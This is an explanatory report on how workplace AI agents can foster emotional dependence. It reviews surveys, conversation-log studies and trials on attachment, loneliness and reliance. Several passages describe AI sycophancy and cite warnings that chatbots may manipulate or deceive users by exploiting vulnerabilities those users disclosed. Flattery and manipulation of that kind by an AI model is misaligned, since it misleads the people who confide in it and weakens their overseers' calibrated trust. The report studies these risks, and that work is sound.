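# Designing workplace AI agents that do not foster emotional dependence

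## What does it mean to depend emotionally on an AI agent at work?

A workplace agent is an AI system, supplied or permitted by an employer, that carries out work tasks and can take actions such as sending messages or changing files. Most of these agents run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, so workers direct them in ordinary language, much as they would a colleague. Some workers also ask the agent for reassurance before a hard meeting, complain to it about a manager, or enjoy its company. For some of them, this may grow into emotional dependence, which means reliance on an AI system for comfort or reassurance that displaces other people or impairs daily life or work.

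Most of the research is on consumer products and students, not offices. It also uses the word "dependence" for several conditions that call for different remedies.

### Agents and companions

Companion chatbots, such as Replika, which launched in 2017, are sold to provide friendship, romance or emotional company. The user is usually also the customer, and users who grow fond of a chatbot come back to it, so the seller has a reason to encourage that fondness. An employer pays for a workplace agent to get work done, and loses working time when employees spend it confiding in the agent.

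That probably makes workplace agents safer than other kinds, up to a point. But IBM, which sells such agents, points out that companies that spend heavily on AI want to see their staff using it, and warns that increasing engagement indiscriminately may have its own drawbacks. A vendor whose contract renewal depends on usage figures would have the same incentive to increase engagement.

The worker may also be unable to switch products, because the organisation chooses the software. In August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and took the older GPT-4o away from most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest that followed on X under the hashtag #keep4o. One user mourned the loss of "Solace", apparently a pet name for the model, and complained of being "stuck on a teams account" without access to the old version.

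According to IBM, many enterprises store and analyse what people type into their AI systems to see how staff or customers use them, though IBM gives no figure. In these workplaces, an employee who tells the agent about a divorce or a panic attack may also be telling the employer, who may well not want this information.

Lawmakers make the same distinction between agents and companions. New York regulates systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal issues, according to the law firm Fenwick in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The statute, as published on the New York State Senate website, excludes any system that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*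 defines a companion chatbot partly by its capacity to meet a user's social needs, and likewise exempts bots used only for a business's operations or productivity.

Both exemptions depend on what the business uses the software for, not on how it behaves, and a workplace agent can behave much like a companion. It may have anthropomorphic cues, which are features that lead people to treat software as a person, such as a name, a voice or a claim to have feelings. It may also show companion-like behaviour, which invites a personal relationship, such as professing affection or discouraging the user from leaving. An agent that remembers an employee's bad performance review and asks a week later how she is coping fits much of New York's definition, but would still seem to fall outside it as long as the employer uses it only for internal work.

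### Attachment, emotional dependence, functional dependence

Attachment is a felt bond with an AI system, shown by affection for it, seeking it out for comfort, or distress at losing it. For example, a claims handler might nickname the office agent, wish it good morning, and be sorry if the IT department replaced it. She is attached to the agent, but she sleeps well and eats lunch with her colleagues, and nothing is wrong with her.

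A hypothetical man on her team takes every sharp email from a customer to the agent before he can bring himself to answer. He has stopped talking to anyone else about bad days, and when the agent goes down he cannot settle to his work. He is emotionally dependent on the agent because the bond, though it may be no stronger than hers, has replaced his conversations with other people and begun to impair his work.

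Functional dependence is reliance on an AI system to get tasks done, with or without an emotional bond. An analyst is functionally dependent on her agent if she can no longer write the database queries it writes for her, even if she would replace it with a faster one without regret.

Working programmers provide a real case close to the analyst's. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, began paying experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The experiment ran into trouble because developers did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that a growing number declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who answered a survey said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.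 Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking Ubers.

METR attributes this mainly to the speed-up that developers expected from AI, and partly to having cut the pay from $150 an hour. Neither reason requires affection for the AI. METR also did not test whether the developers had lost the ability to work unaided, so it found only that they were unwilling to, which is weaker than the analyst's condition. A careless questionnaire could still easily record them as "dependent on AI", in the same category as the man who cannot face his inbox alone.

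*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) separates attachment from "reliance and dependency" more than most work does. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot of Anthropic, where two of the four authors work, and rated attachment and dependency separately, each from none to severe. Mildly attached users have pleasant routines with the AI but keep an independent sense of self-worth, while severely attached users' identities have become enmeshed with it. The researchers treat both attachment and dependency as risk factors, not as harms. As either grew more severe, conversations were generally more likely to carry a risk of false beliefs, borrowed moral judgements or actions at odds with the user's own values. They also deny that losing a skill is a harm in itself, since people who navigate by GPS have mostly lost the ability to steer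 by the stars but are no less in charge of their lives.

Even so, their reliance scale combines practical and emotional reliance. Its moderate level covers both difficulty functioning without the AI and distress when it is unavailable, so a programmer who can't work without the AI could get the same rating as one who feels lonely without it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a definition closer to emotional dependence itself. For OpenAI's consumer product, it treats exclusive attachment to the model as concerning when it comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and it allows for healthy engagement short of that.

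The two conditions often occur together. Of the 1,482 #keep4o posts that Lai collected, about 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for getting things done, about 27% described a bond with it, and 6.3% described both. So nearly half of the posts that described practical dependence also described a bond. One creative professional called the model "my partner in my creative business", which could be read either way. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are performing for an audience, so the overlap could be quite different among ordinary office workers.

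The remedies differ too. An employer worried about functional dependence might keep staff in practice or arrange a fallback for when the system fails. A fallback agent would only give the man with the inbox another place to take his emails. Making the agent colder might help him, but it would do nothing for the analyst.

### Why people respond socially to software

People can treat a program like a person without mistaking it for one. The standard example happened in an office and involved ELIZA, a program for typed conversation that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in the user's sentence, matching the sentence against a stored pattern, and rearranging the user's words into a reply. If the user mentioned a mother who took care of her, ELIZA could print a question about who else in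 the family did. When it found no keyword, it usually printed a content-free remark to keep the conversation going.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) describes how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

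People have since relied heavily on this anecdote, but it is slight evidence. Weizenbaum told it differently over the years. In a later recording that 99% Invisible broadcast, he says that he asked the secretary to his office and sat her down at the keyboard himself. Berry and Ciston (2024), who research ELIZA's history, note that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of Weizenbaum's published transcript. They had discussed whether the women were fictional or composites before concluding that they very probably knew the secretary's name. Her own account is missing, and a wish for privacy does not show that she was attached to ELIZA, let alone dependent on it.

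The story does illustrate the workplace setting well. She was an employee using her boss's program while he stood there, and she asked him to leave and kept typing. A worker whose employer stores the agent's conversations can't get privacy by asking someone to leave the room.

Weizenbaum's explanation has held up better than the anecdote. Suppose a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats." The patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats, and goes on to credit the psychiatrist with knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum argued that speakers supply these assumptions themselves, and that the assumptions preserve their sense of being heard and understood, whether or not they are realistic. That would explain why knowing the truth about the software protects people so little, since the feeling doesn't depend on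 believing that the software has a mind.

Weizenbaum also thought that enough odd replies would break the illusion, and ELIZA's replies quickly stopped making sense once a user stepped out of the patient's role. A modern language model gives far fewer odd replies. It can also agree with its users, which ELIZA could hardly do. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and it supplies some of the understanding that ELIZA's users had to imagine.

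IBM offers a further reason why technical knowledge gives little protection. Emotional reactions come from fast intuition, and people often fail to use what they know when they react. IBM bases this on general psychology, not on a test of workers. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, in The New York Times, reports a recent case similar to the secretary's. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Although their task was to probe the software, they thanked it more often than before and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Some of that was surely politeness. Social responses to software are common and take little effort, and most of them probably don't lead to dependence.

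### How research confuses the three

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used overlapping terms for three things: compulsive use, viewed as an addiction; overreliance on AI for thinking; and emotional bonds. By their count, eight studies examined emotional dependence (they list only seven), and five of those used an addiction framework. Researchers had adapted many of the questionnaires from older ones about smartphones, social media or computers, and one study borrowed items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

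One questionnaire in the review combined attachment, compulsion and preference into a single score. It asked people whether ChatGPT was "like an intimate friend", whether they found it difficult to stop using it, and whether they always preferred it for finding information. Even "functional dependence" has more than one meaning. In one scale it refers largely to trust in the AI's output, while in the addiction literature it refers to dependence that damages a person's functioning.

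Measures of "dependence" can flag people who are not emotionally dependent and miss people who are. Questions about frequency and preference will flag people who are merely efficient, and at work they would flag anyone whose employer has told them to use the agent all day. Dagnino and colleagues call harmless reliance "adaptive delegation" and compare it to relying on calculators. Addiction questions about tolerance and withdrawal can miss someone who has come to prefer the AI to other people, which is close to the core of emotional dependence. A score that mixes these questions also makes correlations hard to interpret. If "AI dependence" correlates with depression in a study, a reader cannot tell whether the depressed people loved the chatbot, could not stop using it, or had handed it their coursework.

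Dagnino and colleagues would count reliance or attachment as dependence only when it involves impairment, loss of control or distress. That seems right and fits the claims handler. The evidence behind any percentage is still narrow for an employer's purposes, since 20 of the 37 studies used university students, 17 came from China, and only three looked at teachers or trainee teachers.

### Four harms

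If attachment alone is not the harm, one possible harm is damage to the worker's wellbeing. An earlier OpenAI study of ChatGPT users found that negative effects were more common among people who thought of the chatbot as a potential friend. OpenAI says the link is not causal, and unhappy people may be more likely to look for a friend.

Relations with colleagues may suffer as well. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) lists social withdrawal among the relational harms that researchers fear. In an office, this could be as small as asking the agent a question that an employee would once have asked a colleague. However, the direction of the effect is unclear. In a 2023 study summarised by IBM, employees who interacted more with AI tended to be lonelier, but some also tended to help their coworkers more.

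Emotional dependence can also harm the organisation by weakening oversight, which is the checking, correcting, stopping and replacing of an AI system by the people responsible for it. Checking depends on trust calibration, or how closely a person's trust in a system matches its actual reliability. A worker who feels that the agent understands her may trust it more than its record justifies. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an analysis of user reactions to the August 2025 switch, argues that attachment also makes a model harder to discontinue, so a provider may keep an old one running despite known safety flaws. OpenAI did bring GPT-4o back within days of the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regarded the attachment as a safety concern in its own right, because users who are attached enough to a model can end up fighting its retirement. Those users were consumers,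 but a department could similarly lobby to keep a faulty agent.

The last harm is that emotional dependence can expose a worker to manipulation. Someone who has confided in an agent has told it what frightens her and what she wants to hear. Five of the conceptual articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed warn that chatbots may manipulate or deceive their users, in some accounts by exploiting vulnerabilities that users had shared. These warnings are based on argument rather than experiments. IBM also lists greater susceptibility to social engineering, which means talking people into giving up access or information, among the risks of emotional involvement with AI at work. An employee's passwords and approvals are worth more to an intruder than most of what a lonely consumer could give away.

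## How common is attachment to AI among workers, and what does it do to them?

Researchers have not yet measured how many workers are emotionally dependent on an AI agent. They have found that many people who use AI at work get some personal support from it, and that severe attachment appears in very few consumer conversations. These findings are compatible because the first is based on surveys of people and the second on records of individual conversations. The best evidence on how AI affects workers is about loneliness, which is a different problem from attachment.

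### What workers report

The most informative survey comes from Constance Noonan Hadley, an organisational psychologist at Boston University, and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They questioned 1,545 US knowledge workers who regularly used AI and published the results in the Harvard Business Review in 2026. To measure support, they adapted the Relationship Functions Inventory, a questionnaire about what people get from their human colleagues. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*, 74% of the workers used AI for at least one kind of personal or social support. They used it for career advice (64%), personal growth and skills (54%), friendship and enjoyment (50%), and emotional support and coping with stress (35%).

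The meaning of these percentages depends on the statements that respondents could agree with, several of which are quoted in HR Daily Advisor's *Is AI an Employee’s BFF?* One was that AI helps them identify opportunities that will advance their career, which a person could also say of a jobs website. (HR Daily Advisor puts agreement with this statement at 74%, not 64%, probably because it used the overall total by mistake.) Two others, behind the 35% figure, were that AI makes stress easier to handle and that it is "empathetic to my needs and emotions." Agreeing with the statement about empathy comes close to attachment, but a worker might agree with the one about stress simply because her agent finished a late spreadsheet for her.

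All these statements are about benefits, so the 35% is not the share of workers who are attached to AI, let alone emotionally dependent on it. A worker who agrees with every statement might not miss the AI if it disappeared, and might still turn to a friend for support on her worst days.

Hadley and Wright also found that 78% of the people they studied used words like "please" and "thank you" with the AI, and 28% described it in human-like terms such as "teammate", "friend" or "personal assistant", not as a tool or platform. The 28% may slightly overstate personal feeling, because "personal assistant" is also a common name for this kind of product. Some comments were less ambiguous. One HR employee called AI "my best friend in my work", and a manager said it "makes me feel heard and important."

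The sample excludes people who rarely or never use AI, so the percentages would be lower for workers as a whole. Opinions also differed widely within the sample. In Digital HR Leaders' *AI, Loneliness and the Future of Connection at Work*, a podcast interview recorded before publication, Hadley says some of the workers would never talk to their AI as a friend and see it strictly as a computer tool.

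The year before, the advisory firm KPMG (2025) had reported a much larger figure, with 99% of employees interested in a workplace chatbot that might become a close friend or "trusted companion". Fortune reported the finding under the headline *Most workers want an AI chatbot to be their work best friends* (Stoller, 2025).

That goes well beyond the answer people gave. Saying you're interested in a product doesn't commit you to using it, and a "trusted companion" could be a friend or just a dependable assistant. Surveys also rarely get 99% of people to agree on anything, so the question was probably very easy to say yes to. HR Dive reports that 98% of the same respondents wanted AI to suggest co-workers who shared their interests, which also suggests that the questions were easy to agree with. Half of them said that technology can create false connections, and 57% would rather have close friends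 at work and a salary 10% below the market than no close friends and a salary 10% above it. These people seem to want human friends quite badly. The KPMG figure is weak evidence that they would accept a chatbot as a substitute, and it doesn't show that any of them already have one.

### What conversation records show

For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic examined about 4.5 million Claude conversations from free and Pro accounts. It excluded writing tasks, such as stories and blog posts, and classed conversations as "affective" if people had an emotional or psychological reason for seeking advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay. It found 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total.

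Most of these conversations were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. People asked about their next career move, and some of the counselling conversations were about stress at work. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive during a conversation. Anthropic does not claim that users felt better afterwards, and it had not studied whether such conversations lead to dependency.

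The later study by Sharma and colleagues rated attachment and dependency separately in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500. Mild attachment and mild dependency each appeared in about 1 in 150. Because the dependency scale covers both practical and emotional reliance, the rate of severe emotional dependence could be lower than 1 in 2,500.

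### People and conversations

Among regular users at work, 35% get emotional support from AI, while 2.9% of Claude conversations are affective and fewer than one in a thousand show severe attachment. Most of this gap could arise because the first figure counts people and the others count conversations. In a hypothetical office, 100 workers each have 200 conversations a month with an agent. Thirty-five of them seek comfort from it twice that month, and all the other conversations are about work. A survey would find that 35% of the workers seek comfort from the agent, while a search of the records would find that 70 of the 20,000 conversations, or 0.35%, were for comfort.

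Estimating the share of users who have affective conversations from the share of conversations that are affective is harder. Suppose that every Claude user has 50 conversations and that 2.9% of all conversations are affective. If the affective ones fall at random, the share of users who have at least one is 1 − 0.971⁵⁰, or about 77%. If a small group of users talk to Claude only about their feelings, the share could be as low as 2.9%. Anthropic did not analyse its 2025 data user by user, so the study cannot narrow this range, and Anthropic says that the lack of user-level analysis makes emotional dependency difficult to study.

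The rate of severe attachment is even harder to convert from conversations to people, because most of an attached person's conversations may show no sign of it. Someone deeply attached to an agent might spend nine conversations in ten on invoices, in which case the 1 in 1,200 figure would understate how many people are severely attached. On the other hand, someone that attached probably talks to the agent a great deal, so a few heavy users could account for most of the severe cases.

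The survey and the records also count different things as support. The worker with the late spreadsheet would tell Hadley and Wright that AI helps her cope with stress, but Anthropic would not have classed her conversation as affective, because it was about a spreadsheet.

Anthropic's figures don't describe workplace agents either, because both studies used consumer traffic, which mixes people at work with students and people at home. Claude is also not a companion chatbot, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic roleplay. An employee on a company account might be more guarded because she knows her employer can read what she types, but she might also spend eight hours a day with the agent, which few consumers do.

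Sharma and colleagues use the term "disempowerment potential" for the risk that a conversation poses to the user's beliefs, values or actions. They found some such risk in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with about 1.2% in business and finance, under 1% in education and careers, and close to zero in software development. Topic is only a rough guide to what work conversations are like, but these figures fit the view that workplace agents are generally safer, as long as workers stick to work. An employee who asks the agent whether her manager is bullying her has moved to a riskier topic.

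### Users like the risky conversations

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The researchers ran the same analysis on these conversations and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions.

Users' approval didn't always last. Some appeared to have acted on a value judgement that was not really their own, or to have sent a message written by Claude that they did not fully mean. They gave lower ratings than usual, and some wrote that they regretted it. But users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still rated the conversations favourably.

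People who rate replies with a thumbs up or down are not typical users, and they probably do so mostly when a reply is very good or very bad. Anthropic also found that riskier conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether this was due to the users, the models or the kind of conversation people chose to rate. Still, the finding is awkward for any employer that judges its agent by user satisfaction. A worker who has just heard from the agent that she is right and her colleagues are wrong will probably give it a good score before any harm occurs.

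### Loneliness and isolation

Hadley and Wright also measured loneliness. On their scale, 16% of the workers were highly lonely at work, 36% moderately and 48% only slightly or not at all, according to CHRO Association's *Keeping the human connection in the workplace in an AI world*. The 52% who were highly or moderately lonely exceeds the one in five workers worldwide who said they felt lonely in a 2024 Gallup poll, cited by HR Brew. Gallup used a different question and sample, so the gap is weak evidence about AI.

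Only 12% of the workers in Hadley and Wright's survey said that AI made them feel less lonely. Hadley told Canadian HR Reporter that talking with AI does not solve loneliness, but that their data do not indicate that it makes people lonelier in general. In the podcast, she said that in preliminary results, workers who used AI for companionship, career advice and the like tended to be a little less lonely than those who did not, although some individuals said that AI made them feel lonelier.

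Hadley takes the small difference as a sign that these workers get some reassurance from the AI. That may be right, but a one-time survey cannot rule out that people who already have a good social life at work chat more with the AI.

Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023) reached a gloomier conclusion in *No Person Is an Island*, the work that IBM summarised. They supported it with experiments, and the paper reports four studies with 794 people in total.

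Tang and colleagues started from the social affiliation model, which holds that people constantly and unconsciously check their dealings with others for signs of acceptance, such as a smile or a friendly tone. They argued that employees deal with AI somewhat as they would with a coworker, so they check for these signs as usual, but the AI gives none. The employees then feel short of company. They may seek people out, for instance by helping a colleague, or they may feel lonely, and then sleep badly or drink.

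Researchers first followed 166 engineers at a biomedical company in Taiwan for three weeks. The engineers reported how often they worked with AI and, a week later, how lonely they felt and how much they wanted contact with others. A week after that, a coworker rated how helpful each engineer was, and a relative who lived with the engineer reported on the engineer's drinking and insomnia. Engineers who used AI more wanted more contact and felt lonelier.

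To test whether AI was the cause, the researchers then ran three experiments. At a property company in Indonesia, they told some consultants, chosen at random, to use AI as much as possible for three working days and told the others not to use it at all. Next, they asked 214 working adults in the US to advise an imaginary lemonade stand, either alone or with the help of a talking AI. They then repeated the Indonesian experiment with 294 employees of a technology company in Malaysia. In all three experiments, the people who worked with AI ended up lonelier and more eager to be around other people than those who worked without it. Average loneliness without AI was about 2.8 points on the researchers' scale at both companies, and using AI added about 2.1 points in Indonesia but only 0.7 in Malaysia.

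The findings on drinking, sleep and helping are less certain. In Taiwan and Indonesia, relatives reported that people who used AI more drank more and slept worse. In Malaysia, where employees reported on themselves, those who used AI drank and slept about the same as those who did not. In the lemonade experiment, the researchers could ask only what people intended to do that evening, and the AI group planned to drink less.

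Tang and colleagues nevertheless count both of the later experiments as support, because they were testing a chain of effects. AI made people lonelier, and lonelier people drank more, so in their statistical model AI indirectly increases drinking by increasing loneliness. That can be true even when the AI group drinks no more overall than the other group, if something else about using AI reduces drinking. But it is a much weaker claim than "AI makes workers drink". The researchers also randomly assigned who used AI, not who felt lonely, so the link between loneliness and drinking is only a correlation, and in Indonesia it was too weak to tell from chance.

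AI increased people's wish for contact, and those who wanted more contact helped their colleagues more. But heavier AI users were not significantly more helpful overall in any of the four studies. In the last two studies, lonelier people were less helpful, which may have cancelled out the gain.

It is also unclear what made people lonely. Someone told to use AI as much as possible may see less of her colleagues. The researchers accounted for the amount and quality of contact people reported with coworkers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of reduced contact from any effect of the AI itself.

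This is evidence about isolation, not attachment, since participants did not have to like the AI. In the last two studies, the researchers asked about people's general attitudes to AI but did not measure whether anyone had become attached to it. They collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and the software did tasks such as estimating property prices and forecasting budgets. Most of the effects were stronger in people with "attachment anxiety", which the paper emphasizes, but the term refers to a lasting worry that other people will leave, not to affection for software.

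The theory may also fit today's agents less well. Tang and colleagues assumed that AI treats everyone much the same and cannot offer personal warmth. An agent that remembers a worker's bad week and asks about it at least imitates the warmth that older software lacked. It might leave the worker less lonely that day but more attached in the long run. That could be why Hadley's preliminary results point slightly in the opposite direction from Tang's, though the two teams also studied quite different people and uses.

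### Fewer questions for colleagues

AI can also reduce contact between colleagues when workers feel no attachment to it. In a global survey reported in FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of employees who regularly use AI said they now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. (The match with Hadley and Wright's 74% is a coincidence.) Over the past year, 71% had come to feel more self-sufficient and 62% more confident about making decisions on their own. Newcomers may be the most harmed because, according to TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*, they are missing out on the social contact through which people learn how a company works.

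ELMO Software surveyed 1,068 Australian employees in the first half of 2026. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* reports that 42% still go to a manager or colleague before AI, while another 44% said it depended on the task. Those who preferred AI mostly gave practical reasons: it was faster (57%), more convenient (44%) or gave better answers (44%). These reasons often reflect just a sensible choice, or functional dependence at most, and none involves affection.

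According to Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025), some engineers at the AI company Anthropic now ask Claude the questions they used to ask each other, and some report fewer chances for mentoring and collaboration. Hadley has noticed that she, too, often no longer contacts the colleague or research assistant she would once have asked.

This matters for emotional dependence because colleagues get to know each other partly through small requests for help. An employee who has stopped asking the colleague beside her how the expenses system works will find it harder to tell him that she is struggling, and may tell the agent already open on her screen instead. None of these surveys followed workers through this sequence, so it remains a plausible guess.

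Axios also cites a survey by Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Among workers who said AI made them more productive, 64% also said they had a better relationship with AI than with their coworkers. Some of them may be attached to the AI, but others may just dislike their coworkers or find software easier to deal with. For example, a communications executive told Axios that Google's Gemini works for him because it is "the colleague with no drama."

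### The case against worrying

Catherine Connelly, who holds a research chair in organisational behaviour at McMaster University, thinks that people exaggerate emotional attachment to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had described users who missed an older version of ChatGPT because nobody in their lives had ever been so supportive. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Are employees building emotional connections with ChatGPT?*, Connelly called such stories "marketing hyperbole" and said that adult professionals know chatbots are tools. She said that if an employee goes to ChatGPT for advice instead of their manager, the employer has a broader problem and needs a manager whom people feel able to approach.

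Her suspicion of the marketing is reasonable, since a company that sells a chatbot benefits from stories about how deeply it moves people. The survey evidence also partly supports her, as nearly three quarters of Hadley and Wright's regular users did not describe AI in human-like terms. When workers say they depend on AI, they often seem to mean practical reliance. In the *Pulse of Work in 2026 Study*, commissioned by GoTo, which sells communications software, 30% of employees felt that they couldn't function without AI, and 39% felt that relying on it too much was eroding their skills. These are serious complaints, but they sound closer to the problem of the analyst who can no longer write her own database queries than to loneliness without the agent.

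Her other argument is weaker. She says professionals know what the software is, but Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to be alone with it. People at work have also grown attached to machines that could not talk.

The best-known case of workers becoming attached to machines involves bomb-disposal robots. Julie Carpenter, then at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel for research published in 2013. They operated their robots by remote control and were clear that the robots were tools, but some named them, and some felt sad or angry when an explosion destroyed one. They insisted that none of this affected how they did their jobs. Carpenter was less sure, because operators need to be willing to send these robots towards bombs without hesitating.

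## How does task use turn into emotional reliance, and what slows it?

Some of Carpenter's bomb-disposal operators grew fond of their robots without looking for company. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional reliance on chatbots usually begins in the same unplanned way. It compares the process to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate for a while before one mentions something personal, and rejects the common picture of a lonely person who downloads a companion chatbot for comfort.

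### From a tense email to a habit

One of their examples is a worker who asks an AI system to help with a tense email and, while explaining the background, vents about the colleague who will receive it. The system responds to the venting as well as the email, perhaps by saying that her frustration is understandable or by suggesting a kinder reading of what the colleague did. She had not asked for comfort, but she feels better and starts to see the software as useful for more than work tasks. The next time she is upset, she can turn to it late at night and without worrying about gossip. If she does, a friend or colleague loses a chance to help her.

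Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones more likely. It happens between people too. Someone who confides in a colleague and gets a warm response will probably confide in that colleague again. Shi and colleagues think the pull is stronger with AI because people are sometimes busy, tired or distracted, so going back to them feels like more trouble after a run of instant, attentive replies.

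Evidence that people become emotionally reliant on AI without intending to is limited. It comes mostly from an analysis of posts in a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. Because everyone in that community ended up interested in AI companionship, employers can't use the posts to estimate how many people get help with a task such as writing an email without becoming emotionally reliant.

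There is better evidence that a single conversation changes people's opinions of a chatbot's emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would prefer to discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation. People who got the chatbot rated its support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Among those who had wanted a human, the conversation raised opinions of the chatbot's support to the level at which people who wanted a chatbot had started.

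People seem to revise their views quickly. But the researchers had told these participants to talk about their feelings and had told the chatbot to be empathetic, conditions quite unlike those of a worker who only wanted a better email.

### The 28-day trial

The main evidence on what people choose later is a trial that researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned some to personal topics and some to non-personal topics, with a new prompt each day, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. They also gave each participant either text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive voice. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 were included in the analysis. Most of the others had skipped too many daily tasks or surveys.

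Before and after, participants ticked what they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or no preference. They could tick more than one.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI (before → after) | Would choose a human (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
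| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* describes the change in the personal group as an 11.6% increase for AI and a 10.3% decrease for humans, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the share who would choose AI rose by more than a third, and the share who would choose a human fell by about an eighth. Even at the end, far more of this group would choose a human than a chatbot.

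Participants could tick both humans and AI, so the fall in the number who ticked humans is more striking than it would be if the question had forced a choice. In the group that talked about anything, the fall was too small to distinguish reliably from the one in the non-personal group. Shi and colleagues recorded whom people said they would turn to, but did not observe whom they actually turned to.

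For an employer, the group that could talk about anything may be the most worrying. Only 9.6% of its conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much. A general-purpose agent with an open text box is closer to this condition than to either of the others. Perhaps a small amount of emotional support is enough to raise the preference for AI, or people talked about their lives in ways the researchers' classifier did not count as emotional support.

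The preferences changed, but the trial does not show that the topics people discussed made them lonelier or more dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had reported those outcomes earlier, and its account changed between versions. The first version linked non-personal topics to greater emotional dependence among heavy users, which would be a concern for workplace agents. It also suggested that voice was somewhat protective at low levels of use. The revised version reports no significant effect of topic or voice on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, so the first version's finding about heavy users deserves little weight.

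In the revision, people who used the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. They chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have kept talking for longer.

Shi and colleagues would probably say that preferences change first and relationships suffer later. That could be right, but over four weeks they observed only the change in preferences.

The non-personal group's results are the most reassuring part of the trial for designers of workplace agents. Participants in this group talked to GPT-4o every day for a month, and their preferences barely changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that path dependence is "a feature of ordinary exposure", but on these figures, exposure without personal conversation had almost no effect. If that holds at work, employers do not need to limit how much people use the agent for work to protect their preference for human support.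 It would be more useful to watch for conversations that move from the task to the worker's own troubles.

Task help is harder to separate from emotional support in real work than it was in the trial, because real tasks come with feelings attached. Trial participants had a prompt to follow, and none of them was writing to a client who had just shouted at them. Shi and colleagues propose that the system notify users when a conversation has shifted from task help to emotional support, since people may not notice the shift themselves. The trial did not test such a notice, so its effect is unknown, and a worker could easily find it patronising.

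### What the agent remembers

If reliance builds up over many conversations, an agent that stores them might speed it up. When the agent recalls what a worker told it last week, she feels known and tells it more, which gives it more to recall.

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) looked for this loop in 24 university students. Each student talked with a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The agent opened every session after the first by mentioning something from an earlier one. When students felt better remembered, they were more comfortable discussing personal matters in the next session. But the score for feeling remembered also included whether the agent "understands me", which nearly measures closeness itself. Students who already enjoyed the agent also tended to feel better remembered by it. Every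 student used the same agent, so the study could not show what would have happened without the memory.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's had neither. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated conversation than on either kind of personalisation, though personalisation made some difference to how people shared information and took advice.

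Akbulut and colleagues also summarise longer-running work by Hannah Rose Kirk and others. In one trial, giving a chatbot access to past conversations did not affect users' social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

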